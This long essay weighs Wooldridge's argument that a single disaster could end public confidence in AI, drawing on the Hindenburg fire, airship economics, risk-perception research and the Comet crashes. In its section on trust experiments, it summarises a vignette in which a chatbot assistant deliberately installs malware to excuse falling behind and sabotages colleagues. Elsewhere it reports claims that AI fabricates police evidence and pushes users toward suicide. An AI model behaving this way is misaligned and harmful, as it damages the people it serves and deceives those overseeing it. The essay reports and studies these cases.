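The LZ 130 made 30 flights and landed for the last time on 20 August 1939, twelve days before Germany invaded Poland. Workers had built only the first ring of a larger ship, the LZ 131. In early 1940 Göring ordered both *Graf Zeppelins* and the unfinished ship scrapped, as their metal could be used in warplanes. Workers had cut them up by late April. On 6 May, exactly three years after the fire, the army blew up the hangars at Frankfurt.

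Göring had never liked airships. Airminded's *Empires of the Sky* (2020), a historian's review of Alexander Rose's book of that name, quotes him calling the last Zeppelin "rubbish" just before its destruction. In ZRS the Movie's account of his visit, he adds that a single match would set the whole airship on fire. If he did say that, he was thinking of the *Hindenburg* in 1940, but by then he was also running an air force at war and had better uses for the aluminium.

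### Lost confidence and the lost gas

Wooldridge's fourth link holds here only if lost public confidence stopped the airships. The best contemporary evidence for this loss is a New York Times headline of 8 May 1937, in which experts foresaw a costly loss of passengers unless somebody ended the "unsafe" stigma. Scarola (2017), in *3 Ways the Hindenburg Disaster Improved Aviation*, quotes it and concludes that public trust was already fatally shaken. But the headline's "unless" left room for a remedy, and the Germans had helium in mind. *The Hindenburg Disaster*, Cartwright's encyclopedia article, makes the narrower, safer claim that the fire and the film of it ended the use of hydrogen airships for paying passengers.

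Rose, however, found that American feeling did not turn against airships after the fire, and that Americans were fairly supportive of selling helium even to Nazi Germany, according to Airminded. The votes in Congress are consistent with this. In Germany, the LZ 130 drew crowds throughout its summer appearances in 1939, including 10,000 people who waited in heavy rain at Würzburg and some 200,000 at its final landing display near Essen. These crowds are weak evidence of public trust, because watching an airship from a field takes less trust than sleeping in one over the Atlantic. The flights were also state propaganda, put on partly as cover for the radio work. Public opinion seems to have held up better than legend has it, but whether people would have kept flying is unknown, because nobody could buy a ticket after May 1937.

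Wooldridge could fairly reply that this is too much to ask. Eckener stopped the flights because he expected passengers to stay away, and an expected loss of confidence can end a business just as a real one can. That is roughly what happened to hydrogen passenger ships, in less than a week. But the German state and the company's workers still paid for a new ship after the fire, and by early 1938 the company had started another, larger one.

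The fire also made German passenger airships dependent on a foreign government. Until 6 May 1937 they flew on hydrogen, which the Germans could make themselves. Afterwards they needed helium, which the United States controlled, at a time when the German government was giving the Americans good reasons to refuse. Ickes's veto would have mattered little if the company had still been willing to carry passengers in hydrogen airships. The fire was therefore necessary to what happened in those two years, but the attempt to resume stopped only because Ickes, who objected to Germany and not to airships, refused the helium.

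The war came third and led to the ships being scrapped, but by then the passenger service could no longer be saved. An American science magazine ran the headline *Germany Abandons Airships Because They Lack Helium* on 12 August 1939, when the LZ 130 was still flying and the invasion of Poland was almost three weeks away.

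## Whether airships would have lasted without the fire

If the *Hindenburg* had landed safely, or if Ickes had sold the helium, the Zeppelin company would have carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1938. But it would soon have had to compete with aeroplanes, because American and British factories were already building ones that could fly from New York to Europe in about a day. These aeroplanes were a substitute for the airship, meaning another technology that does the same job well enough for users to switch to it. If airships would have lost their passengers to aeroplanes anyway, the fire only hastened their end, and Wooldridge's comparison is much weaker.

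### Twice the speed

Dennistoun Burney argued in *Airships for Transport*, a newspaper article of June 1937, that aviation had only speed to sell. The *Hindenburg* cruised at about 76 mph, and Burney doubted that any airship would ever exceed 90. Imperial Airways, the British state-backed airline, had new flying boats (aeroplanes with a hull that lands on water) that cruised at 160 mph, and he expected 250 mph within a few years. He also expected the airship to lose its advantage in comfort, because American firms were building flying boats twice the size of the British ones.

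That left the airship between the liner and the aeroplane in speed. By Burney's figures, the *Queen Mary* took five days to cross the Atlantic, the airship took about three, and an aeroplane would need 24 hours or less. People in a hurry would take the aeroplane, and others could enjoy a great liner. The airship could still offer a smooth, quiet passage without seasickness, but Burney thought larger flying boats would be steadier too.

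He had doubted airships before the fire. *Design Aspects of Zeppelin Operations from Case Histories*, a 1970s workshop paper by Maiersperger, quotes him in 1929, when his own R100 was nearly finished, calling the airship's commercial value doubtful because it could not land without elaborate help or ride out rough weather on the ground. Charles Lindbergh, the first person to fly the Atlantic alone, had reached much the same view after looking over the first *Graf Zeppelin*. He said it was too slow and that between the steamer and the aeroplane "there is no niche for the rigid airship", a remark quoted in a New York Review of Books article on Eckener's career.

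*Boeing's Model 314 Clipper Flying Boat* (Pomata, 2001) gives the history of the Boeing 314, the aeroplane that filled the gap. Pan American Airways ordered six on 21 July 1936, in the middle of the *Hindenburg*'s first season and more than nine months before the fire. The first flew in June 1938. On 28 June 1939 Pan American began the first scheduled aeroplane passenger service from New York to Europe, stopping for fuel in Ireland or the Azores and crossing in less than a day if the weather allowed. The boats had a dining room with china and linen, sleeping berths and a honeymoon suite. A one-way ticket to Marseilles cost $375, while the *Hindenburg* had charged $400 for a journey that took more than twice as long. The Boeing could seat 74 people, almost exactly as many as the *Hindenburg* had berths for in 1937, but it carried far fewer overnight, when the beds were made up.

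*Lighter-Than-Air Vehicles*, a chapter that the US Office of Technology Assessment wrote in the early 1980s, compares the economics of the *Hindenburg* with those of the Douglas DC-3, the most advanced airliner of 1937. The DC-3 cruised twice as fast, and moving one seat one mile cost between a third and a half as much. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the DC-3 could not carry passengers across an ocean and so did not compete with the *Hindenburg* in 1937, but it shows where costs were heading. A vehicle's productivity is its payload multiplied by its speed, so an aeroplane that flies twice as fast with the same load does twice the work, and its owner can spread the wages and the purchase price over twice as many tickets.

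Airships had other handicaps. Headwinds delay a slow aircraft more than a fast one, as the *Hindenburg*'s last crossing showed. Maiersperger points out that German passenger airships never attempted the North Atlantic in winter, while only a few years later inexperienced crews were flying warplanes over it all year round. He also thinks that the number of crew an airship needed for each passenger might alone have decided between profit and loss. (He was a retired US Air Force officer who had also published an article called "Airships? Not Again", so he was hardly neutral.)

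### What helium would have cost

After the fire, Eckener turned to helium, which would have made the ship safer but hurt the business. A gas's lift is the weight of the air it displaces minus its own weight. At sea level, a cubic metre of air weighs about 1.225 kg, compared with 0.085 kg for hydrogen and 0.169 kg for helium. Helium therefore lifts only about 7 per cent less than hydrogen, even though it is twice as heavy.

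As on the LZ 130, the whole loss comes out of the payload, the part of the load that earns money. Burney put an airship's payload at about 11 per cent of its displacement, the weight of the air it pushes aside. A ship of 200,000 cubic metres, the size of the *Hindenburg*, displaces 245 tonnes of air, which gives a payload of 27 tonnes.

| | Hydrogen | Helium |
|---|---|---|
| Lift of one cubic metre | 1.140 kg | 1.056 kg |
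| Lift of 200,000 cubic metres | 228 tonnes | 211 tonnes |
| Frame, engines, fuel, crew and stores | 201 tonnes | 201 tonnes |
| Left for payload | 27 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

The ship loses 17 tonnes of lift and keeps only 38 per cent of its payload. Burney's article, as printed, gives the payload as falling to 50 per cent, but his rounded figures give 36 per cent, since taking 7 from 11 leaves 4. Perhaps he was allowing for weight savings, or the newspaper garbled the number. The result depends heavily on the 11 per cent figure. If the payload on hydrogen was 34 tonnes, or 14 per cent of displacement, then 50 per cent is correct.

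Seventy-two passengers, at 100 kg each with their luggage, weigh about 7 tonnes, so a helium ship could in principle have carried them all by leaving most of the freight behind. But their cabins, food, water and stewards would have added weight, and the airship needed mail and freight to cover its costs, at least in Lehmann's 1930 plan.

In *Measures for Improving the Zeppelin Airships for Long Distance Transportation*, a lecture to the German Academy of Aviation Research, Dürr (1938) gave a capacity of 70 passengers with hydrogen and 50 with helium, after a series of weight cuts. The usual figures are 72 for the Hindenburg, which flew on hydrogen, and 40 for its sister ship, the Graf Zeppelin II, which was redesigned for helium. If a crossing costs the same either way, switching to helium raises the cost per seat by 40 per cent on Dürr's numbers and 80 per cent on the usual ones, excluding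 the cost of the gas.

The gas was a smaller expense than the lost fares. Burney thought that filling the *Hindenburg* would cost at least £20,000 even in America, and shipping helium to Europe also meant shipping hundreds of tons of steel cylinders. But the price had fallen a long way by the time the LZ 130 was ready. ZRS the Movie's *The Zeppelin Reborn*, a magazine article of the period, gives it as about a cent a cubic foot. At that price, the 300,000 cubic feet lost on each crossing would have cost $3,000, while carrying 32 fewer passengers at $400 each would have cost the company $12,800.

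Engineers could have recovered part of the loss, but Burney and Dürr disagreed about how. Burney suggested a bigger ship. Larger airships are more efficient, and he thought one twice the *Hindenburg*'s size might carry passengers on helium as cheaply as the *Hindenburg* did on hydrogen. Dürr rejected this as the easy path, because a bigger hull needs more helium and leaks more of it. He preferred to make the ship lighter. Gas cells of silk instead of cotton would save 3 or 4 tonnes, partly because they let in less moisture, and replacing the rigid walkway through the middle of the hull with a tensioned cable would save nearly 2 more. Together these changes would recover about a third of the 17 tonnes lost. He also had stronger wire ropes that cut the weight of the main rings by almost a quarter.

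In June 1938, more than a year after the fire, Dürr was still describing a future helium ship that would come close to the *Hindenburg*'s speed and lift. It might have worked, but there was little time. Burney estimated that it would take three years to build the first very large ship and six to build a fleet, and he expected flying boats to be running daily between New York and Southampton by then.

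### Reasons to think airships had time left

In January 1937 Eckener told American engineers that the competition between airship and aeroplane was "really non-existing". He thought fast steamers, airships and aeroplanes each had a separate place on the North Atlantic. His claim about competition was correct for the market that winter, since no aeroplane carried paying passengers across the North Atlantic until more than two years later.

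Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American, was interested in airships too. Miller's *Pan Am Lighter Than Air* recounts that he sat on the board of Pacific Zeppelin Transport, a company that hoped to run airships across the Pacific. Pan American's records also include a detailed 1928 memorandum for an Atlantic airship company, from a time when the airline owned only short-range aeroplanes. In late 1936 Trippe and his wife crossed the ocean in the *Hindenburg* and enjoyed it, but by then he had committed $4.8 million to Boeing. The board seat kept the airship option open with little commitment, so the aeroplane order is much better evidence of what he expected.

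The Germans were spending money too. The Zeppelin operating company formally ordered the LZ 130 on 30 June 1936, three weeks before Pan American signed for its Boeings, and in December it decided to buy the LZ 131. These were large investments by people who knew the business, but they relied partly on state support, which made up 43 per cent of the company's income in 1936, down from 53 per cent the year before. That casts doubt on the claim in the magazine article of the period that the *Hindenburg*'s first Atlantic season had proved the rigid airship commercially profitable. The older *Graf Zeppelin* had done worse. According to Airminded's review of Alexander Rose's history, it averaged nine passengers a flight on its South American route in 1932 and depended largely on stamp collectors who paid for letters that had travelled by Zeppelin.

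Even Burney, who wanted Britain to spend its public money on flying boats, thought airships could have "perhaps another decade or even two" of usefulness if they had a safe lifting gas and a German government willing to keep paying for them. He thought they needed government money because he doubted that private investors would pay for something with so short a life.

Eckener himself eventually gave up the argument. In his 1949 memoirs, which Maiersperger quotes, he wrote that the airship's role in commerce seemed to have ended after a brief period of glory, because "speed and time saving are trump cards". He had by then watched a world war transform the aeroplane, so we can infer little from this about what he could have known in 1937. His concession still carries weight, because he had as much reason as anyone to blame the fire or the Americans.

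### How historians divide

The popular account is close to Wooldridge's. The Irish Times' *Zeppelin concedes the battle for the skies* says the losses of R101 and the *Hindenburg* turned public opinion strongly against airships, which were then more or less abandoned. History Today's *The Hindenburg Disaster and the End of the Airship Era* says both that aeroplanes had already caught up technically and that the sight of the fire helped to dampen the public's enthusiasm forever.

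Many specialists think the fire was a secondary cause. Tom Crouch, a curator at the US National Air and Space Museum, says in Smithsonian magazine's *What Really Felled the Hindenburg?* (2017) that "the age of the rigid airship had already passed, anyway". The same article says that aeroplanes could not yet cross the Atlantic, so "already passed" goes too far for the one route where the *Hindenburg* still had no rival in the air. Crouch's claim is easier to defend if he means that nobody outside Germany was still building rigid airships. Dourado, in *Cargo airships could be big*, writes more carefully that by 1937 there were clear signs that airships would not last, and cites the DC-3, the Boeing 314 and the post-war Lockheed Constellation. Only the DC-3 had flown by the time of the fire, but Pan American had already ordered the Boeing 314.

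Rose's *Empires of the Sky* (2020) tells the story as a rivalry between Eckener and Trippe. Rose finds that American opinion did not turn against airships after the fire, which removes the main support for the popular account that the fire ended them. This doesn't show that Trippe had already won, and Airminded's reviewer thinks the two men mostly didn't compete, because their routes hardly overlapped. HistoryNet's review gives Trippe more credit, saying that he won the route between the United States and Europe and so helped to destroy the commercial airship's appeal. Guillaume de Syon's *Zeppelin!* (2001) is mainly about why the airship had such a hold on the popular imagination.

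De Syon's subject matters here because a technology sustained by enthusiasm may be easier to end than one sustained by customers. Sawers, in *The Rigid Airship*, observes that all but the most devoted admirers forgot the airship very quickly after its series of disasters, and concludes that the enthusiasm had "shallow roots" because it rested only on hopes. Worrall (2015), in *Why Dreaming Big Can Be a Huge Waste of Time And Money*, interviews a harsher critic, an author who classes the Zeppelin as a "pathological technology", one that people pursue for emotional rather than rational reasons. In this version of the history, which helps Wooldridge most, the airship was a fragile business with a devoted public, few paying users and a government covering the losses. A spectacular fire could well end such a business, but this version also limits the comparison to technologies that are fragile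 in the same way.

### What the fire caused and what it hastened

The fire caused the end of passenger flights in hydrogen airships, and no aeroplane had anything to do with that.

*Lighter-Than-Air Vehicles* says that the fire and the approach of war "hastened" the end of passenger airships of every kind, but that the fundamental cause was their growing inability to compete with aeroplanes. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and no German airship could have kept flying to New Jersey once Britain was at war. Without the fire, the service would therefore have run for about 28 months longer, and it would have competed with Pan American's passenger flights for the last nine weeks.

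Burney's guess of a decade or two assumed peace, and it is still the best estimate for a world with neither the fire nor the war. By that estimate, passenger airships would have ended between 1947 and 1957. In the real world, the war stopped the Zeppelins and improved their rivals. Factories built the Douglas DC-4 in large numbers as a military transport, and in 1946 it and the Constellation replaced even Pan American's flying boats, on which passengers had crossed the Atlantic in comfort seven years before. The Constellation cruised at 340 mph, more than four times the *Hindenburg*'s speed. A Zeppelin company that had survived until then would have faced a much stronger competitor than Burney described.

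Two more safe seasons in those 28 months could have brought in the American partners Eckener was courting, and an American company would have had helium without needing permission to export it. But those partners would have been buying ships just as Trippe was showing that an aeroplane could do the trip in a day.

### A dead technology?

On the fifth link, permanence, Wooldridge is right about large airships carrying passengers across oceans. None has done so since May 1937.

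Fear of fire cannot explain why passenger airships have been gone for so long. American companies could have filled passenger ships with helium at any time, and they already had two airlines on paper to run them. One, Pacific Zeppelin Transport, existed until 1957 without opening a route. The crashes of the *Akron* and the *Macon*, both helium ships, had probably put investors off. The fire left the market empty for two years, but from 1939 investors could put their money into aeroplanes that were already crossing the ocean, and that competition kept airships from returning.

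Other airships did well after 1937. The US Navy's blimps, which had no rigid frame and kept their shape by gas pressure, used helium. During the Second World War they hunted submarines, escorted convoys and searched for survivors, according to Defense Media Network's *A Very Short History of Postwar Military Airships*. They suited this work because they could stay up for a very long time on little fuel. In 1957 one flew for 11 days and covered 9,000 miles without refuelling. The Navy was still flying airships 25 years after Lakehurst, with crews who had presumably all seen the film of the *Hindenburg*. It announced the end of the programme in June 1961 and made its last airship flight on 31 August 1962, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

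Passengers have come back too, in tiny numbers. The Zeppelin NT, a helium airship with a light internal frame, first flew in 1997. A new company with the same name as the *Hindenburg*'s operator, Deutsche Zeppelin-Reederei, has sold sightseeing flights in it from Friedrichshafen since 2001, and had carried more than 55,000 people by 2009. Goodyear's advertising "blimps" are now Zeppelin NTs too. London Reconnections' *How glamour, romance, & aesthetics are essential for an airship revival* calls this "a minuscule market", which is fair, but some people are evidently still willing to fly in a Zeppelin.

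Plans for a larger revival appear regularly. *Why the airship failed* (1975), a paper for the Royal Aeronautical Society, remarked on the surprising amount of talk about new rigid airships. The current schemes are mostly for freight. The developer Flying Whales, which has yet to open its service, claims that its airship would cost 58 to 86 per cent less to use than the specialised aircraft that now carry outsized cargo. Pathfinder 1, a 407-foot rigid airship from the American company LTA Research, serves mainly to demonstrate the technology.

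*Lighter-Than-Air Vehicles* predicted about forty years ago that if airships returned, it would be for new kinds of work, such as lifting heavy loads over short distances or keeping watch for days, and not to compete with long-range aeroplanes. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's textbook chapter *Airships, Blimps, & Aerostats* lists public perception among the obstacles builders still face, alongside regulation, cost, a shortage of hangars and the weather.

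## How one accident can change confidence in a whole technology

Americans do not seem to have turned against airships after the *Hindenburg* burned, so the airship is weak evidence for Wooldridge's third link, that one failure destroys confidence in a whole technology. The link may still hold for other technologies. Psychologists began studying the subject in the 1970s, when many people feared nuclear power far more than its death toll seemed to justify.

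### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

In one early questionnaire study, psychologists asked experts, students and members of two civic groups to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk by choice, whether they can control it, and whether it kills many people at once. All four groups gave similar average ratings. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale.

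Paul Slovic, one of the researchers, summarised the work in *Perception of risk* (1987), published in the journal *Science*. By then, people had rated 81 hazards on 18 qualities. Many of the ratings overlapped. For example, people who thought a hazard uncontrollable also tended to think it catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings which rise and fall together, reduced the qualities to two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread if people find it frightening, uncontrollable, imposed on them and able to kill many at once. It scores high on unfamiliarity (Slovic called this "unknown risk") if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear reactors scored high on both, bicycles scored low on both, and microwave ovens scored high only on unfamiliarity.

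The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk mostly followed the number of deaths expected in a year.

These ratings show which technologies people fear, but not how an accident changes their minds. Slovic explained this with "signal value", meaning how much an accident changes people's sense of the chance of further and worse ones, regardless of how many people it kills. A train wreck can kill dozens without making people doubt the railways, because they think they understand how trains crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause much more alarm if people conclude that nobody has the technology under control.

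A strong reaction to a small accident can be rational. Suppose someone estimates the chance of disaster on the next trip by adding one to the number of past disasters and dividing by the number of past trips plus two, a standard rule for learning from few cases. The number of deaths does not affect this estimate, so a small accident raises it as much as a large one. If a railway has had 99 disasters in ten million trips, one more raises the estimate by 1 per cent. If a new kind of vehicle crashes after 998 safe trips, the estimate doubles, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

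By this measure, the *Hindenburg* fire had mixed signal value. People already knew that hydrogen was dangerous, but after the fire the Zeppelin company's admirers could no longer say that the gas was safe in German hands.

AI is also hard to place on Slovic's map. It is new and hard even for experts to explain, and *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports guide for journalists, lists both qualities among those that increase fear. Yet hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and have seen them get things wrong. They learn little about AI's risks from one more invented fact, but would learn a good deal if an AI agent shut down a hospital.

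### How alarm spreads

A year later, Slovic helped to write a larger account that included signal value. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes do enormous damage to an industry.

The process starts with an event, or merely a report of one. Few people witness it, so most rely on "amplification stations": scientists, safety agencies, news media, campaign groups, and their own friends and colleagues. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on an altered version. Four features of the information can increase public alarm: its volume, open disagreement among experts, dramatic presentation, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud in stories about nuclear power. Heavy coverage may frighten people even when it is balanced, because they are easier to scare than to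 reassure.

People then use rules of thumb and cues from the groups they belong to to judge what the event means and whether worse is likely to follow. They may start to avoid a place or product altogether, a reaction that Kasperson and colleagues call stigma. Customers stop buying, campaigners demand new laws and insurers raise their prices. These responses can cause further alarm that affects firms, and even technologies, with no part in the original event.

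Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese after bacteria turned up in it. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then people around the world cut their consumption of the cheese from all producers by more than a quarter. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released radiation that was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter rules and reduced operation at reactors worldwide. It may also have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering. If so, alarm about one technology can spread to others that have nothing in common with it except that the public finds them mysterious.

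Social processes can also make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues point to radon gas in houses, smoking, and driving without a seat belt, all serious, well-documented dangers that the public took little interest in.

A theory that covers both panic and indifference can fit any outcome afterwards, and it predicts nothing unless it can identify in advance which events will cause which. The paper proposing it calls it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaves it to later research to show whether it can predict anything. The amplifier metaphor is also awkward, because an amplifier makes an existing signal louder, but the paper denies that there is any true level of risk apart from people's experience of it. It is therefore unclear what the newspapers are supposed to be amplifying. For Wooldridge's purposes, the largest gap is that the theory describes how alarm spreads but not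 how long it lasts. The paper lists the durability of stigma among the things not yet known.

### The film and the recording

Four newsreel companies had crews on the field at Lakehurst before the Hindenburg crashed, according to Live Science's *Hindenburg Crash*, because celebrities flew on the airship and thousands of people came to watch it land. The Chicago radio station WLS had also sent a reporter, Herbert Morrison, and a sound engineer, Charles Nehlsen, to record the opening of the 1937 season.

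Cinemas across the United States and Canada showed film of the fire the day after it happened, according to *How did they get that?*, an account of newsreel work. A customs broker drove the Movietone company's film to New York by eleven on the night of the fire. The laboratory had developed it by half past twelve, and editors cut it in another half an hour. Aeroplanes were carrying prints abroad before daybreak. Learning on Screen's *Hindenburg Disaster*, from a British newsreel catalogue, lists a Movietone version released on 20 May under a title that presented the loss as a further mark against airships in general: "Hindenburg's Fate Adds Another Victim to Toll of Airships".

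Morrison later recalled that he cried "Oh, the humanity!" because he thought everyone on board had died. On the same recording, after learning that there were survivors, he said he hoped it was not as bad as he had made it sound, according to the National Archives' *Scenes From Hell*. Listeners first heard parts of the recording the following day, so Smithsonian magazine is mistaken in saying that tens of thousands of people heard Morrison live. NBC soon played the recording on both its national networks, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2015).

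Klein, writing for History.com, credits both the film and the recording with making the fire more famous than deadlier airship accidents. *And that's the way it was*, a short piece from the Columbia Journalism Review, makes the same point about fame but adds that the disaster shattered public confidence in airships. The cameras are a good explanation of why people remember the fire, but they aren't evidence that people lost confidence. Don Adams, a historian at Lakehurst, told Live Science that people were afraid of hydrogen ships after the fire, but that they also became less willing to fly on a Nazi airship as Hitler grew more powerful. If he is right, some of the lost confidence was in Germany rather than in airships.

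A country can give up on airships without seeing film of a crash, as Britain did after R101. The *Hindenburg* pictures may have influenced later generations more than the people of 1937. The photography site PetaPixel's *89 Years Later, It's Still Incredible How Good the Images* (2026) calls the fire the first air disaster that both still and film cameras recorded. Most people born since have seen those images and know nothing else about airships, so they can easily assume that the fire ended airship travel.

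### Does one AI's failure count against the others?

The French cheesemakers' misfortune raises the question of whether people think worse of other AI systems after one fails, which psychologists can test.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. Each group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in the same job in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The corresponding averages were 4.81 and 4.30 in a representative American sample of 300, who read a different story, and 5.30 and 4.78 among 202 people with a background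 in technology.

The gap is consistent but only about half a point. These three studies also lacked a comparison group that read no failure story, so they cannot show how much the stories changed people's minds. Longoni and colleagues traced the gap to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. People generalized from one algorithm's failure to others whether they did well or badly on a 16-question quiz about AI.

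*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested this effect with a proper comparison group. About 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally. A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans.

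| Whom people rated | After harmless conduct | After harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

*Average expectation of immoral behaviour, from 1 (low) to 7 (high), in the experiments by Manoli and colleagues.*

A bad chatbot and a bad human assistant did similar damage to the reputations of chatbots and assistants. But Ezal's sabotage raised suspicion of all AIs by more than a point when Ezal was an AI, and had no detectable effect on how people viewed humans in general when Ezal was human. This is the best experimental support for Wooldridge's third link, because it shows blame spreading from one system to AI in general. It doesn't show a collapse in confidence, since people still expected less wrongdoing from AIs than from humans after reading about the sabotage,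 and the experiment measured moral opinions, not willingness to use AI.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured something closer to use. Its 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, and each decided 30 times whether to accept its answer. Their opinions of the AI carried over only partly from one task to the next. When someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. People also changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified. Grammar mistakes that should have lowered an estimate by 20 points would therefore lower it by about 10, and lower the estimate for travel planning by 3 or 4.

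The damage shrinks at each step, which weakens Wooldridge's argument. But these errors were small and harmed nobody, and Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few visible mistakes reduced trust in an algorithm more than they should have. They also describe an experiment by Richardson and others in which one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

The kind of mistake may affect confidence as much as the number of mistakes. *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study in which people read too much into an AI's failure at something humans find easy. People who saw a driverless car run into a stationary fire engine, which a human driver would easily avoid, might conclude that the system was bad at everything.

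People must also notice the error and blame the AI for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate chatbots persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate ones 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the inaccurate chatbots persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the accurate ones did no better.

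Blame is less predictable. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI. A mistake by the technician lowered their trust in the technician but did not measurably change their trust in the AI. In one older study that Manoli and colleagues review, 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for a road accident, especially if the victim died. In another, 513 people blamed an AI less than a person or a company for a decision that caused harm. An accident may do little to AI's reputation if a human was closely supervising, whatever the software did.

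Wooldridge's claim is about decades, and none of this research can show whether changes in confidence last that long. The participants in the studies by Longoni and Manoli gave their ratings straight after reading a story, and those in Jones's experiments had five conversations of at most five minutes each. Manoli and colleagues mention a follow-up weeks or months later as future research.

### Harms that nobody films

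*The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that Wooldridge is waiting for the wrong thing, because AI's disasters are already happening, one at a time and out of sight. The post alleges that an insurer's algorithm refuses claims and patients die at home, that AI invents evidence in police reports, and that chatbots push people towards suicide. It says separate lawyers handle each case and settle it quietly. On this view, the *Hindenburg* changed minds because 36 people died in front of reporters, whereas the public never sees AI's victims together. The post adds that people who expected one great scandal to bring down social media or commercial surveillance are still waiting for it.

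This is partly a moral complaint. Anyone who says that a catastrophe *could* discredit AI implies that the harm so far does not count, and the post compares this to a sinner who plans to repent later. Wooldridge could accept the complaint and still be right about what changes public opinion.

The objection is well supported as a prediction. Nieman Reports makes the same contrast between a plane crash and heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people but frightens the public less because its victims die separately. The experiments by Jones and colleagues also support it, since a patient who never learns that the software was wrong has no reason to stop trusting it. The post's claim that powerful institutions deliberately keep the cases separate is less convincing. Some companies surely prefer private settlements, but the public can overlook scattered cases without anyone hiding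 them, as it does with heart disease.

However, one of the post's own examples does not fit the objection. It describes Teslas that crash and burn in front of horrified witnesses and rescuers, with a picture from Korea. Cars, delivery robots and drones work in public places, where passers-by have phones and the machines often carry cameras themselves, so a failure there can be as visible as the one at Lakehurst. Three Mile Island also counts against the objection. The public saw nothing burn there, but following a single event at the same time was enough to change people's confidence in nuclear power.

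Filmed car crashes are also familiar, which should lower their signal value. But cars from the same maker may all run the same software. If that software caused a crash, people would be right to worry about every other car that uses it, whereas one human driver's crash is little evidence about the next driver.

Whether that worry would spread from cars to chatbots and medical software may depend on how similar people think the systems are. When Longoni and colleagues told some participants that the algorithms in question had little in common, the extra blame for algorithms disappeared. After a deadly crash, every AI company that did not make cars would tell its customers that its software had little in common with the car's. That would be harder to say if the car ran on the same model as the chatbot.

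## What happened to other technologies after a notorious accident

Jet airliners, Concorde, nuclear power and gene therapy each had an accident that people still remember. Their histories help show whether lost confidence returns after ten or twenty years, which experiments lasting a few minutes cannot do. Jet travel and gene therapy recovered, but supersonic travel ended. Nuclear power is harder to classify because most reactors kept running while many countries stopped building new ones.

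### The Comet and the jets that followed it

The British de Havilland Comet began the world's first jet passenger service in May 1952. It cut the journey from London to Tokyo from 86½ hours to 36 and carried more than 30,000 people in its first year, according to the page *de Havilland DH.106 Comet 1 and 2* on manufacturer BAE Systems' heritage site.

Three Comets then broke up in the air in less than a year. The first crashed in a thunderstorm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing 43 people, and investigators blamed the weather. On 10 January 1954 another fell into the sea off Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland modified every part its engineers suspected, and service resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third broke up near Naples with 21 people aboard, and the Comet model lost its certificate of airworthiness.

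*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how investigators found the fault. They put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights, and after 1,830 simulated ones it split at the corner of an escape hatch window. The windows were nearly square, and stress built up at their corners until the metal cracked from fatigue, the weakening caused by repeated loading. Searchers then recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof that had cracked in the same way.

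The Comet complicates Wooldridge's first link, that commercial pressure brings under-tested products to market. De Havilland was racing to be first with a pressurised jet, but it tested a prototype fuselage to twice the normal working pressure, well above the required 1.33 times. The same fuselage later survived 16,000 cycles in a fatigue test, more than the 10,000 flights the company planned for each aircraft. But the earlier overload had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet that carried passengers, so the test overstated how long those aircraft would last. The Elba aircraft crashed after only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft after 900.

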